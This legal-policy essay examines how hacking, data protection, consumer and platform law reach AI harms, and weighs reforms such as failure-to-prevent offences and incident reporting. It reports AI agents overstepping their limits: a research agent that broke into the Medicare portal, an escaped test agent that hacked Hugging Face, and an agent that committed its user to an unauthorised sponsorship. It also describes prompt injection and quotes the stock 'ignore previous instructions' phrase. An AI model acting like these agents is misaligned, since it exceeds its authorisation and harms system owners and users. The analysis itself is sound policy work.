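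The gain from the UN Convention against Cybercrime is some way off. The treaty enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. Propp (2026), *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that as of 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it and three had ratified it, and the United States had done neither. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that all three, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, have attached conditions. Azerbaijan, for example, will punish illegal access only if the intruder got past security measures with a dishonest or criminal purpose, which would exclude nearly every accident with an AI agent.

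Governments are discussing a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and a UN meeting in January will consider whether to negotiate one. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. It also suggests liability for firms that provide technical support, advertising or payment services if they "knew or should have known" that criminals were using them. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI and extremism, and has a catch-all provision for other harmful acts online.

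The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and Anjum and Abdalla note that the convention's technology-neutral wording can already apply to crimes committed with AI. But no hacking treaty now contains a standard of carelessness such as "should have known". That standard might cover an AI developer that ignored signs of misuse, but it would also let governments prosecute companies for what dissidents write with the companies' tools.

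## What goes wrong when old statutes are stretched to cover AI?

When a court stretches a criminal statute to cover an AI accident, it widens the offence for everyone, because the same words apply to people who have never used AI. Broad offences also give prosecutors more discretion and discourage research into what models can do. Stretching a civil statute does less harm, because the defendant risks having to pay money or obey an order rather than going to prison.

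### Defining crimes in advance

A state may punish people only under a law that already covered their act when they did it. This gives people a fair chance to stay within the law and leaves legislators to decide what to punish. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds Britain and every EU country to this principle.

Under the US rule of lenity, courts read a criminal statute in the defendant's favor if it is still ambiguous after they have studied its text, structure and history. Judges disagree about how much ambiguity this takes. Several Supreme Court opinions require "grievous" ambiguity, which judges seldom find. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, however, the Ninth Circuit resolved "any ambiguity" in the CFAA against liability, as Wu notes. A prosecutor would have very little chance of persuading that court to read "intentionally" as covering carelessness.

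The vagueness doctrine goes further, because it lets a judge refuse to apply a statute at all. A criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and it must not invite arbitrary enforcement. The CFAA has come close to failing this test. Kerr's *Norms of Computer Trespass* quotes a 2001 ruling that the meaning of "without authorization" had "proven to be elusive", and lists seven federal cases in which guilt depended on that meaning.

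In 2009 a judge applied the vagueness doctrine to the CFAA in the case of Lori Drew. She had helped run a MySpace account in the name of an invented boy, who befriended her 13-year-old neighbour Megan Meier and then turned on her. Megan killed herself. Missouri prosecutors found no state offence to charge. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace was based, charged Drew with hacking, arguing that the false profile broke the site's terms and so made her access unauthorised. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours, but the judge threw out the verdict, partly because users could not tell which breaches of a website's terms were crimes. A manipulative chatbot could do the same kind of harm, and a hacking statute would be just as poorly suited to punishing it.

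Germany's constitution bans punishment by analogy. A court may interpret an offence, but it may not extend it beyond what its words can mean, however similar the new conduct is. The Nazi government abolished this protection in 1935 and told judges to follow "sound popular feeling". In the 1890s, Germany's highest court twice ruled that tapping power lines was not theft, because theft meant taking a "thing" and electricity was not one. Parliament made taking electricity a separate offence in 1900. In 1986 it added an offence of computer fraud, because ordinary fraud required deceiving a human being. A German court could not treat an AI agent as the person who intended a break-in, even if that seemed the sensible result.

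### A looser meaning of intent

Suppose a court wanted to convict a laboratory over an escaped agent, and held that people intend any access they know their software might gain. That reading would also cover a librarian who runs a link checker, a program that follows every link on her college's website to find dead ones. She knows that it sometimes follows a link with a password built into it and ends up in another organisation's private pages, though she has no wish to see them. She is now careless at worst, which is not enough for a conviction, but under the new reading she would have committed a federal crime. If the program also crashed the other organisation's server and cost it money, she would be guilty of the damage offence in section 1030(a)(5)(C), which does not require any fault regarding the damage.

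A court that stretched an old statute to cover AI could not limit the new reading to AI companies, because the same wording applies to every defendant. The Supreme Court held in *Clark v. Martinez* (2005) that giving the same words a different meaning for each group would be "to invent a statute rather than interpret one".

### Aaron Swartz and the 2022 policy

Aaron Swartz, a programmer who campaigned for open access to research, was entitled to use JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. Between September 2010 and January 2011, he downloaded millions of its articles over MIT's network. When JSTOR and MIT blocked him, he changed his computer's identifying details, and later connected a laptop to the network from a wiring closet. JSTOR settled with him and did not want a prosecution, but federal prosecutors charged him with four felonies, then raised the number to thirteen, most of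 them under the CFAA. The charges carried a theoretical maximum of decades in prison, although prosecutors offered him a deal of a few months for pleading guilty to all of them. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, aged 26, less than three months before his trial was due.

Kerr thought the charges were a fair reading of the law at the time, so prosecutors may not have stretched the statute. But the gap between the plea offer and the maximum sentence put great pressure on Swartz to give up his right to a trial, and no court ever ruled on his defence. Congress did not pass Aaron's Law, a bill that would have narrowed the CFAA.

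In May 2022, the Department of Justice for the first time told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The policy covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. It does not cover someone who finds a flaw in order to extort the owner. Under the policy, breaking a website's terms, such as by using a pseudonym on a social network that bans them, is also not enough for a charge. That would probably have ruled out the case against Drew. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge.

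The policy apparently still stands. Moving the announcement to the department's web archive did not repeal it, and there is no public sign of a withdrawal. But an attorney general could drop it at any time without asking Congress, and it does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue under the CFAA. In June 2026 the president also instructed federal prosecutors to prioritise cases of hacking with AI, which could matter to a researcher who uses an AI agent.

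### Britain's promised defence

British researchers want the Computer Misuse Act to include a defence that courts would have to apply. At the moment they depend on prosecutors' judgment. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who told a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told him not to worry, because the Crown Prosecution Service would consider the public interest. But prosecutors did pursue Daniel Cuthbert, who was convicted in 2005 for testing a donation website that he feared was fake.

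Peers and MPs have repeatedly proposed a defence for researchers and then withdrawn their amendments. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence that would let researchers "spot and share vulnerabilities", Computer Weekly reported. The opposition wanted a firmer commitment, and in February 2026 it proposed making ministers review the need for a defence within 12 months. MPs withdrew the proposal after assurances from the government (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In May, the King's Speech promised reform in a National Security Bill.

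According to The Record's sources, who had been briefed on the plan, the defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. A researcher who found a flaw would have to stop without checking that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and officials estimated that there were about 300 of them, or 0.4% of the workforce. They would also have to do the tests personally, so a researcher who used an AI agent to scan might lose the defence. The proposals do not address this. When an MP asked in February about easing limits on security professionals' use of AI tools, Jarvis replied only that the review was continuing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

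The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal and had to balance research against national security. Officials reportedly fear that a broad defence would help criminals who claim to be researchers. That worry is reasonable, but the American policy addresses it with a test based on what the researcher did and why, rather than on professional certification.

The latest known position, from the summer, is that the government expects the change to come in a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*. That bill appears to be separate from the National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which Parliament has already passed.

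British campaigners argue that other countries do better. SecurityBrief UK lists eight jurisdictions they cite, including Portugal, which recently exempted public-interest research, and Germany. But in August, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Germany's computer science society, recommended changing the German hacking offences.

### People who test AI models

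This problem is even less settled for researchers who test AI models. They try to make a model misbehave before criminals do, often by prompt injection, which is writing input that makes the model act against its designer's aims. The standard example is input telling the model to ignore its previous instructions.

Albert, Penney and Kumar concluded in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024) that there is a reasonable, though not definitive, case that such testing breaks the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They find the case clearest for a tester who has no right to use the model at all. If she gets past a login and extracts information, she has intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Her good motives are no defence, because courts ask only whether the access was her conscious objective.

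Most testers have ordinary accounts, so the issue is whether they exceed their authorised access. Under *Van Buren*, that depends on whether they enter an area of the computer that is off limits, and it is unclear what counts as an "area" of a language model. Suppose a tester's prompt makes a chatbot reveal private training data. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into telling him a secret. If exceeding access requires entering a new area, she has not done so, because, like the thief, she stayed outside. But other passages in *Van Buren* refer to obtaining information from places that are off limits, and on that reading she may be liable.

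Extracting information does not usually count as damage under the CFAA. A prompt that disrupts the service or degrades the model for other users could count, because a federal appeals court has held that a union's flood of calls and emails can damage a company's systems. Albert and colleagues think that free speech might protect a tester who writes prompts in plain English. The closest precedent they found is a 2008 dispute over MIT students' plan to give a conference talk on how to ride Boston's subway free. The transit authority claimed that the talk itself would breach the CFAA. The judge thought this reading too broad, but the case settled without a full opinion.

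*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the opposite view, calling it "a stretch" to treat asking a question the company did not want answered as hacking. This is the better reading, especially in the Ninth Circuit, where most of the leading American laboratories are based. Still, a tester who would probably win in court may not be able to afford the case, and companies do call such prompting hacking. In 2024, OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts to gather evidence for the newspaper's copyright suit.

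The Justice Department's policy may not help every tester, because it covers research on a "security flaw or vulnerability". Someone who checks whether a companion app encourages self-harm is studying safety, and a prosecutor might not count the problem as a security flaw. Researchers can avoid most of the risk by running open-weight models on their own machines. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) cites legal guidance that research confined to one's own devices does not violate the CFAA. The legal doubt therefore mainly affects tests of models available only through a company's servers, which include the most capable ones.

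In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), 23 researchers proposed as a remedy that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. More than 350 others signed a letter in support. Such a promise gives no protection from criminal charges, so the researchers also want governments to issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbours of their own. Government protection matters most where the output is itself illegal. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether models can produce child abuse images, since such testing is otherwise a crime.

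Albert and colleagues support company promises but also want Congress to narrow the statute. Most new AI legislation doesn't address the issue. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the research-protection project Disclose.io, found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in the ten American bills it examined. The bills regulate developers, but they could still affect researchers. Michigan's, for example, would require developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model", and a cautious developer might respond by cutting off customers whose legitimate security work looks like an attack.

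### Who gets prosecuted

When an offence covers common conduct, prosecutors can start with a person and look for a crime. Robert Jackson, then US Attorney General, warned in 1940 of the prosecutor who would "pick people that he thinks he should get". *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes how the CFAA's breadth made it a tool against business competitors, journalists, researchers and whistleblowers. A defendant can rarely avoid prosecution by pointing to others who did the same thing. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the defendant must show both that prosecutors spared similar people and that they had a discriminatory purpose.

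This concern is greater with state consumer statutes, because they are even broader and voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. In November 2023, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton began investigating Media Matters under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, had reported on advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on Elon Musk's X. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the investigation as probable retaliation for the reporting. Paxton has since sued OpenAI under the same statute while running for the Senate with Musk's backing.

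This does not make the Texas case against OpenAI wrong, and other states have made similar allegations. A fairer test is whether an office applies its theory to every company that does the same thing. Texas took no action over deepfakes made with Grok. Broad statutes are also easy to stop enforcing. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr after the agency's leadership changed, although Congress had not amended the statute.

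### Narrow mandates and false assurance

A regulator can judge an AI system only on the matters its statute covers. Italy's data protection authority let ChatGPT return in 2023 once OpenAI had met its privacy conditions. Those conditions were appropriate for a privacy regulator, but meeting them did not show whether the model could help a hacker. Someone who read that ChatGPT had satisfied its regulator might easily have thought it had been checked for that too.

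Different laws can also require opposite things. In 2025, a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, as evidence in copyright litigation, and OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users. Similarly, an authority that ordered a laboratory to erase an agent's logs because they contained personal data might destroy the best record of a break-in. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the British government conceded in 2021 that relying on existing regulators could produce contradictory approaches and overlapping mandates. Four British regulators had formed a forum the year before to coordinate their work, but it cannot give them powers that none of them has.

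In December 2025, Australia set aside earlier proposals for mandatory AI guardrails and based its National AI Plan largely on existing law. The Medicare break-in happened six months later, and by November 2026 the government was planning AI regulation. New rules might not have prevented the break-in, but the long list of statutes that apply to AI had made the law look more complete than it was.

### The case for using old law

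Courts have long applied old statutes to new technology, and often well. American prosecutors use a wire fraud statute from 1952 against internet scams. In 1921, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the theft conviction of a dentist who had tampered with his electricity meter. The German result was the opposite, but few people would call the Dutch decision unjust.

European human rights law lets judges clarify an offence step by step, provided that the result fits the essence of the offence and people could reasonably have foreseen it. In 1995, the European Court of Human Rights applied this test when it upheld the conviction of a British man for raping his wife, although English judges had only just abandoned the rule that a husband could not commit that crime. A British judge who extended section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act to cover carelessness would have trouble meeting it, because Parliament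 required intent and knowledge there and used recklessness only in other sections.

Courts can also correct overreach, as the Drew judgment, *Van Buren* and the Media Matters ruling did, but they do so slowly. *Van Buren* came twenty years after the ruling that called authorisation "elusive". In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, researchers who planned to create fake accounts to test employment websites for discrimination sued in June 2016 because they feared prosecution. The court held in 2020 that breaking a site's terms was not a CFAA crime.

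The best argument for using old law is that victims cannot wait for new legislation. Legislators move slowly and may not know what to write. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that experts at a workshop thought it too early for comprehensive legislation on AI vulnerabilities because legal understanding was still immature. Megan Garcia could not have held Character Technologies to account if she had needed a chatbot statute first.

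Garcia, however, could rely on civil claims such as negligence, which judges have developed case by case for centuries and which compensates victims without sending anyone to prison. A victim like Hugging Face can bring the same kind of claim, so a court can refuse to stretch a hacking offence and still leave the victim a way to seek compensation.

A refusal to stretch an old statute can also prompt legislators to act. After the prosecution over a break-in to the Duke of Edinburgh's electronic mail failed, Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act, largely in response to the break-in, as Lord Clement-Jones recalled in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2024). Missouri extended its harassment law to online messages in 2008, before Drew's trial began. If the prosecutors in either case had won by stretching an old statute, legislators would have had less reason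 to write a better one.

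## Which gaps are left, and what would close them?

The widest gap concerns break-ins that nobody intended, especially those that start in a developer's own tests. The table applies the four families of law to six situations. "Reached" means a case would be fairly straightforward, and "Arguable" means it would depend on a disputed point of law or on facts that are often missing.

| Situation | Computer misuse law | Data protection law | Consumer law | Platform law |
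|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to break in | Reached: he intends the access, and the AI is his tool | Reached if he takes personal data | Not reached: he has no customers | Not reached: a break-in is not content on a platform |
| An over-eager agent hacks during a lawful errand | Not reached, unless the user knew it would | Arguable: a business that runs the agent is probably the controller | Arguable: covers lies to the business's customers, but probably not a break-in elsewhere | Arguable: only a very large service such as ChatGPT must assess the risk |
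| A developer's test escapes | Not reached: nobody intended the access or knew of it | Arguable: covers only personal data that the agent takes | Arguable: only if the company misled customers about its testing | Not reached: the model has no public users |
| A developer releases a model that hacks well | Arguable in Britain, if the developer believed misuse was likely | Not reached: an ability to hack is not personal data | Arguable: covers false safety claims, not the ability | Arguable: duties on very large EU services, and on hosts that receive a report |
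| Manipulation for profit | Not reached: no unauthorised access | Arguable: covers misuse of personal data, not the pressure itself | Reached for lies, arguable for emotional pressure | Arguable: duties on very large EU services |
| Political manipulation | Not reached: no unauthorised access | Arguable: only if it uses voters' personal data | Not reached: nobody is buying anything | Arguable: very large EU services must assess effects on elections |

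Even the "arguable" entries for an escaped test overstate the laws' reach, because neither a data protection authority nor a consumer regulator could hold the company responsible for the break-in itself.

### What private law adds

Victims can also sue. To win in negligence, a victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and caused a kind of harm it could have foreseen. Foreseeability is hard to prove with AI agents because, as Yao points out, a developer cannot predict which steps an agent will take. Some scholars reply that courts should ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. After the incidents of 2026, a developer could hardly deny that agents sometimes break into systems.

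Yao thinks this reply establishes a duty of care but does not show how to divide the blame. His example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the Davos forum. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000. He had authorised the agent to approach the organisers but not to agree to the sponsorship. Under Yao's proposed standard of care, an agent would be expected to check the limits of its task, be open about what it does not know, confirm important steps with the user and keep a log.

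Negligence claims over hacking also face an important limit, because courts in England, Australia and most American states are reluctant to compensate a stranger for purely financial loss. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost trade after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face would have to argue that its compromised servers were damaged property, while OpenAI would describe the cost of investigating and rebuilding them as purely financial loss.

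Treating an AI agent as an employee could help the company using it avoid liability. The law firm Mallesons' *Agentic AI* explains that Australian employers are generally not liable for an employee who goes off "on a frolic of their own", and a company would describe a rogue agent the same way. The firm advises organisations to assume that they are liable, since AI agents are IT systems and not employees, although it knows of no Australian case on the point. It cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's misleading statements.

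California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, settles part of this argument by barring the defence that an AI acted autonomously. This takes away OpenAI's simplest defence against Hugging Face, but the law creates no new claim and does not resolve the dispute over financial loss.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products, even if they were not careless. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and EU countries must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, unless the victim uses that property or data only for work. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

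The directive could therefore help the family of a teenager whom a companion app encouraged to harm himself, which is an improvement on consumer law. It would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals and their heirs or representatives can claim. It also does not cover a model that the developer is still testing and has not put on the market. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims, then withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such a law after the recent incidents, including harm that occurs during testing.

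### A failure-to-prevent offence

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare break-in. Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of AI regulation and a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit that offence if it was responsible for developing an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct and it failed "to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government has promised only to consider these options and has published no draft.

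Britain's model is its offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025. A large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The offence applies even if no manager knew about the fraud. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

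An exact Australian copy of this design would not work for AI, because a person must first commit the fraud and software is not a person. The Australian proposal avoids that problem by starting from the model's conduct. Its drafters would have to define "harmful conduct", and one workable definition is conduct that would be a crime if a human did it with the required intention. That would cover hacking and fraud but not rudeness.

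They would also have to decide who has the burden of proof. In Britain, the company must prove that its procedures were reasonable. The Australian wording makes the failure part of the offence, so prosecutors might have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, using evidence that the company holds.

The chief objection is that nobody knows what reasonable steps are for a technology this new. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that Michael Duffy of Monash University welcomed the proposal but expects problems in proving fault and in "working out if harms were foreseeable". Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer interviewed in Taylor's *Humans or robots?* (2026), questions whether criminal law is suited to behaviour that companies may be unable to predict. Britain's experience with its older bribery offence is not very reassuring. Most large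 cases, including Rolls-Royce's £497 million agreement in 2017, ended in settlements, so juries have said little about what a company has to do.

### Would OpenAI have been guilty over Medicare?

The offence could not apply to a break-in that happened before Parliament passed it, and Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have breached the new laws. The facts of the incident are still a good test of what those laws cover.

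OpenAI developed the model, and the agent ran commands on a server that it had no permission to control. The dispute would be about OpenAI's precautions. According to Information Age, the agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models have. In the Hugging Face test, OpenAI had a reason to leave some safeguards off, because it was measuring hacking ability. It had no obvious reason to do that for research on medical spending, so keeping them on looks like a reasonable step, at least for an agent with access to live websites.

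Monitoring is the other obvious step. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. A system that paused the agent after the first attempt would have prevented the second, even if nobody was watching. OpenAI found the break-in almost two months later, in a review of billions of past runs.

OpenAI would point out that nobody could check that many runs by hand. It could also say that in June no laboratory expected a research agent to hack a government website. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the hack the first such incident that any government had been told about. But OpenAI's staff had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet when they should not, which makes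 the defence much weaker.

A court would probably find that OpenAI had not taken reasonable steps. It is less certain whether there was enough harm, because the agent took no personal information and left one small file, and the government called the direct effects minor. OpenAI would have a good defence if the offence required real damage, but would probably be guilty if unauthorised access were enough.

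OpenAI took a month to tell Services Australia about the break-in, but the delay would not affect the verdict because the break-in had already happened. Punishing the delay would require a separate duty to report.

### Incident reporting and a regulator

Existing breach-notification rules mostly bind the organisation that loses the data. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, recommends that the government consider making AI developers report safety incidents by a deadline, including "misaligned behaviour" by their models (Recommendation 3), on the grounds that developers know most about how their models behave. It found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method.

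A short deadline seems justified. Stanciuc reports that Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, said exploiting a security flaw used to take about two and a half years and now takes about 10 hours with AI. The Medicare portal's flaw stayed open for nearly three months after the agent used it. Australian businesses already have 72 hours to report a ransomware payment, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*.

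Deciding what companies must report is harder. Models often do unexpected things, and a regulator that received a report of every one would learn very little. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, is too narrow because it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Neither the Medicare nor the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified on that ground. A better rule would require a report whenever a model enters a computer system without the system owner's permission.

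Companies may object that prosecutors could use their reports as evidence against them. Recommendation 4 suggests protection modelled on Australia's "limited use" rule, which restricts what officials may do with information about a cyber incident. But that rule has an exception for criminal offences, so a new failure-to-prevent offence could undo much of the protection. A duty to report also covers only what a company finds, so unless the law requires monitoring as well, a company could avoid reporting by not looking.

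The planned regulator could impose that requirement. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six duties for AI companies, including keeping security controls at every stage of development, managing serious risks, reporting incidents and allowing independent tests of their models. Under such rules, a company without security controls would break the law even if nothing had gone wrong. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The EU's AI Act already imposes comparable duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

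A regulator needs qualified staff to be effective, however. Information Age reports that the Australian Computer Society asked who would do the testing and how anyone would know they were qualified. The government also has to reach companies based in California. Recommendation 2 proposes encouraging them to do research, training and safety work in Australia, which would give the government more leverage.

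### General rules for agents

Another way to close the gap is a general rule on who is legally responsible when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it. In 2010 the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed holding programmers and users guilty of an AI's offence if it was the natural and probable consequence of their conduct, even if they did not intend it.

The objection to such a rule is that ordinary users would be the easiest to convict. The Australian who asked his assistant for a better place on a gym waitlist might be guilty of hacking. Each new report of a misbehaving agent would also make the next incident more "probable", so people could become criminals by using a popular product normally.

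The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper sets out these difficulties in English law but proposes no reforms. The Commission's earlier work on self-driving cars, with the Scottish Law Commission, led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under that Act, a company must take responsibility for how a self-driving car drives before the car can go on the road, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. Regulators can fine the company, and hiding safety information from them is a crime. A similar rule for AI agents would name the responsible company in advance and protect users who gave lawful instructions. It would be harder to write, because driving is one activity with well-known rules, whereas a general agent can do almost anything on a computer.

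### Civil liability in Congress

American proposals rely more on liability to victims. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This is almost exactly Hugging Face's situation, since its difficulty under the CFAA is that nobody at OpenAI intended the access. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

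Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would likewise make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Semafor). Senators from both parties want criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models (*Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, Law360).

Congress could go further and make developers strictly liable, as American companies that use explosives generally are. Victims would then not have to prove that a developer was careless or show what it knew at the time. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) makes the supporters' argument that this would move the risk from society to the companies that hope to profit.

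The objection to strict liability is that a careful developer would pay as much for a given accident as a careless one. Small firms and universities might stop testing dangerous capabilities, while a company worth hundreds of billions could treat the payments as a cost of business. Liability also does little about the worst outcomes, such as a prolonged failure of a country's power grid, because no developer could pay for the damage.

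### Amend the old offences or write new duties?

Legislators could instead amend the hacking statutes so that carelessness is enough for an offence. The argument for this is that the wrong is the same whatever the technology. A student whose computer worm escapes from a laboratory can do as much damage as an AI agent, but a statute limited to "frontier models" would not cover the student. Police and courts already know the old offences, and an offence that names no technology does not go out of date when technology changes. In April 2026, two months before the Medicare break-in, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still treated established laws, regularly reviewed, as the foundation of the government's approach.

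The case for separate duties is that a careless-hacking offence would threaten everyone who runs software, as the librarian's link checker showed. Creating one would also take more work in Australia, because the states and territories have their own versions of the federal offences (Chambers, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). AI duties can be limited to the few companies able to control the risk. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors compared making Australian businesses responsible for flaws in models they did not build to telling drivers to install their own airbags (Journal of Cyber Policy, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*). In September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the US Senate for mandatory standards set by the government rather than the companies (ARI, 2026).

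Britain has chosen to regulate only how people use AI. Ritchie and colleagues trace that policy back to 2018 and quote a 2022 paper in which the government promised to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Such a policy misses a test that escapes containment, because nobody is using the model yet.

New duties on developers are a better remedy for escaped tests than criminal law, which can be kept in reserve, because what went wrong at OpenAI was a lack of precautions, not a decision to hack. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney expects civil penalties to be the main sanction. He points to workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can bring criminal charges. Toby Walsh disagrees, saying AI companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and wants their leaders to face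 criminal liability.

### Political manipulation

None of these repairs clearly covers a model that changes voters' minds with false claims. Reporting duties and failure-to-prevent offences apply only after an incident, and misled voters may never notice that one has happened. Australia's planned duty to manage "serious risks" could cover political persuasion if the regulator chose to include it.

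A regulator could require developers to measure how persuasive their models are, as researchers did in the large British experiment, and to publish the results alongside those of their hacking tests. It could also make companies disclose when they have trained or instructed a model to favour a candidate or party. Disclosure is easier to defend than a ban, because the government does not have to decide which opinions are harmful. But disclosure rules would not stop a foreign government from running an open-weight model on its own computers, and a high persuasion score would not show whether the model had persuaded people with lies or with good arguments.
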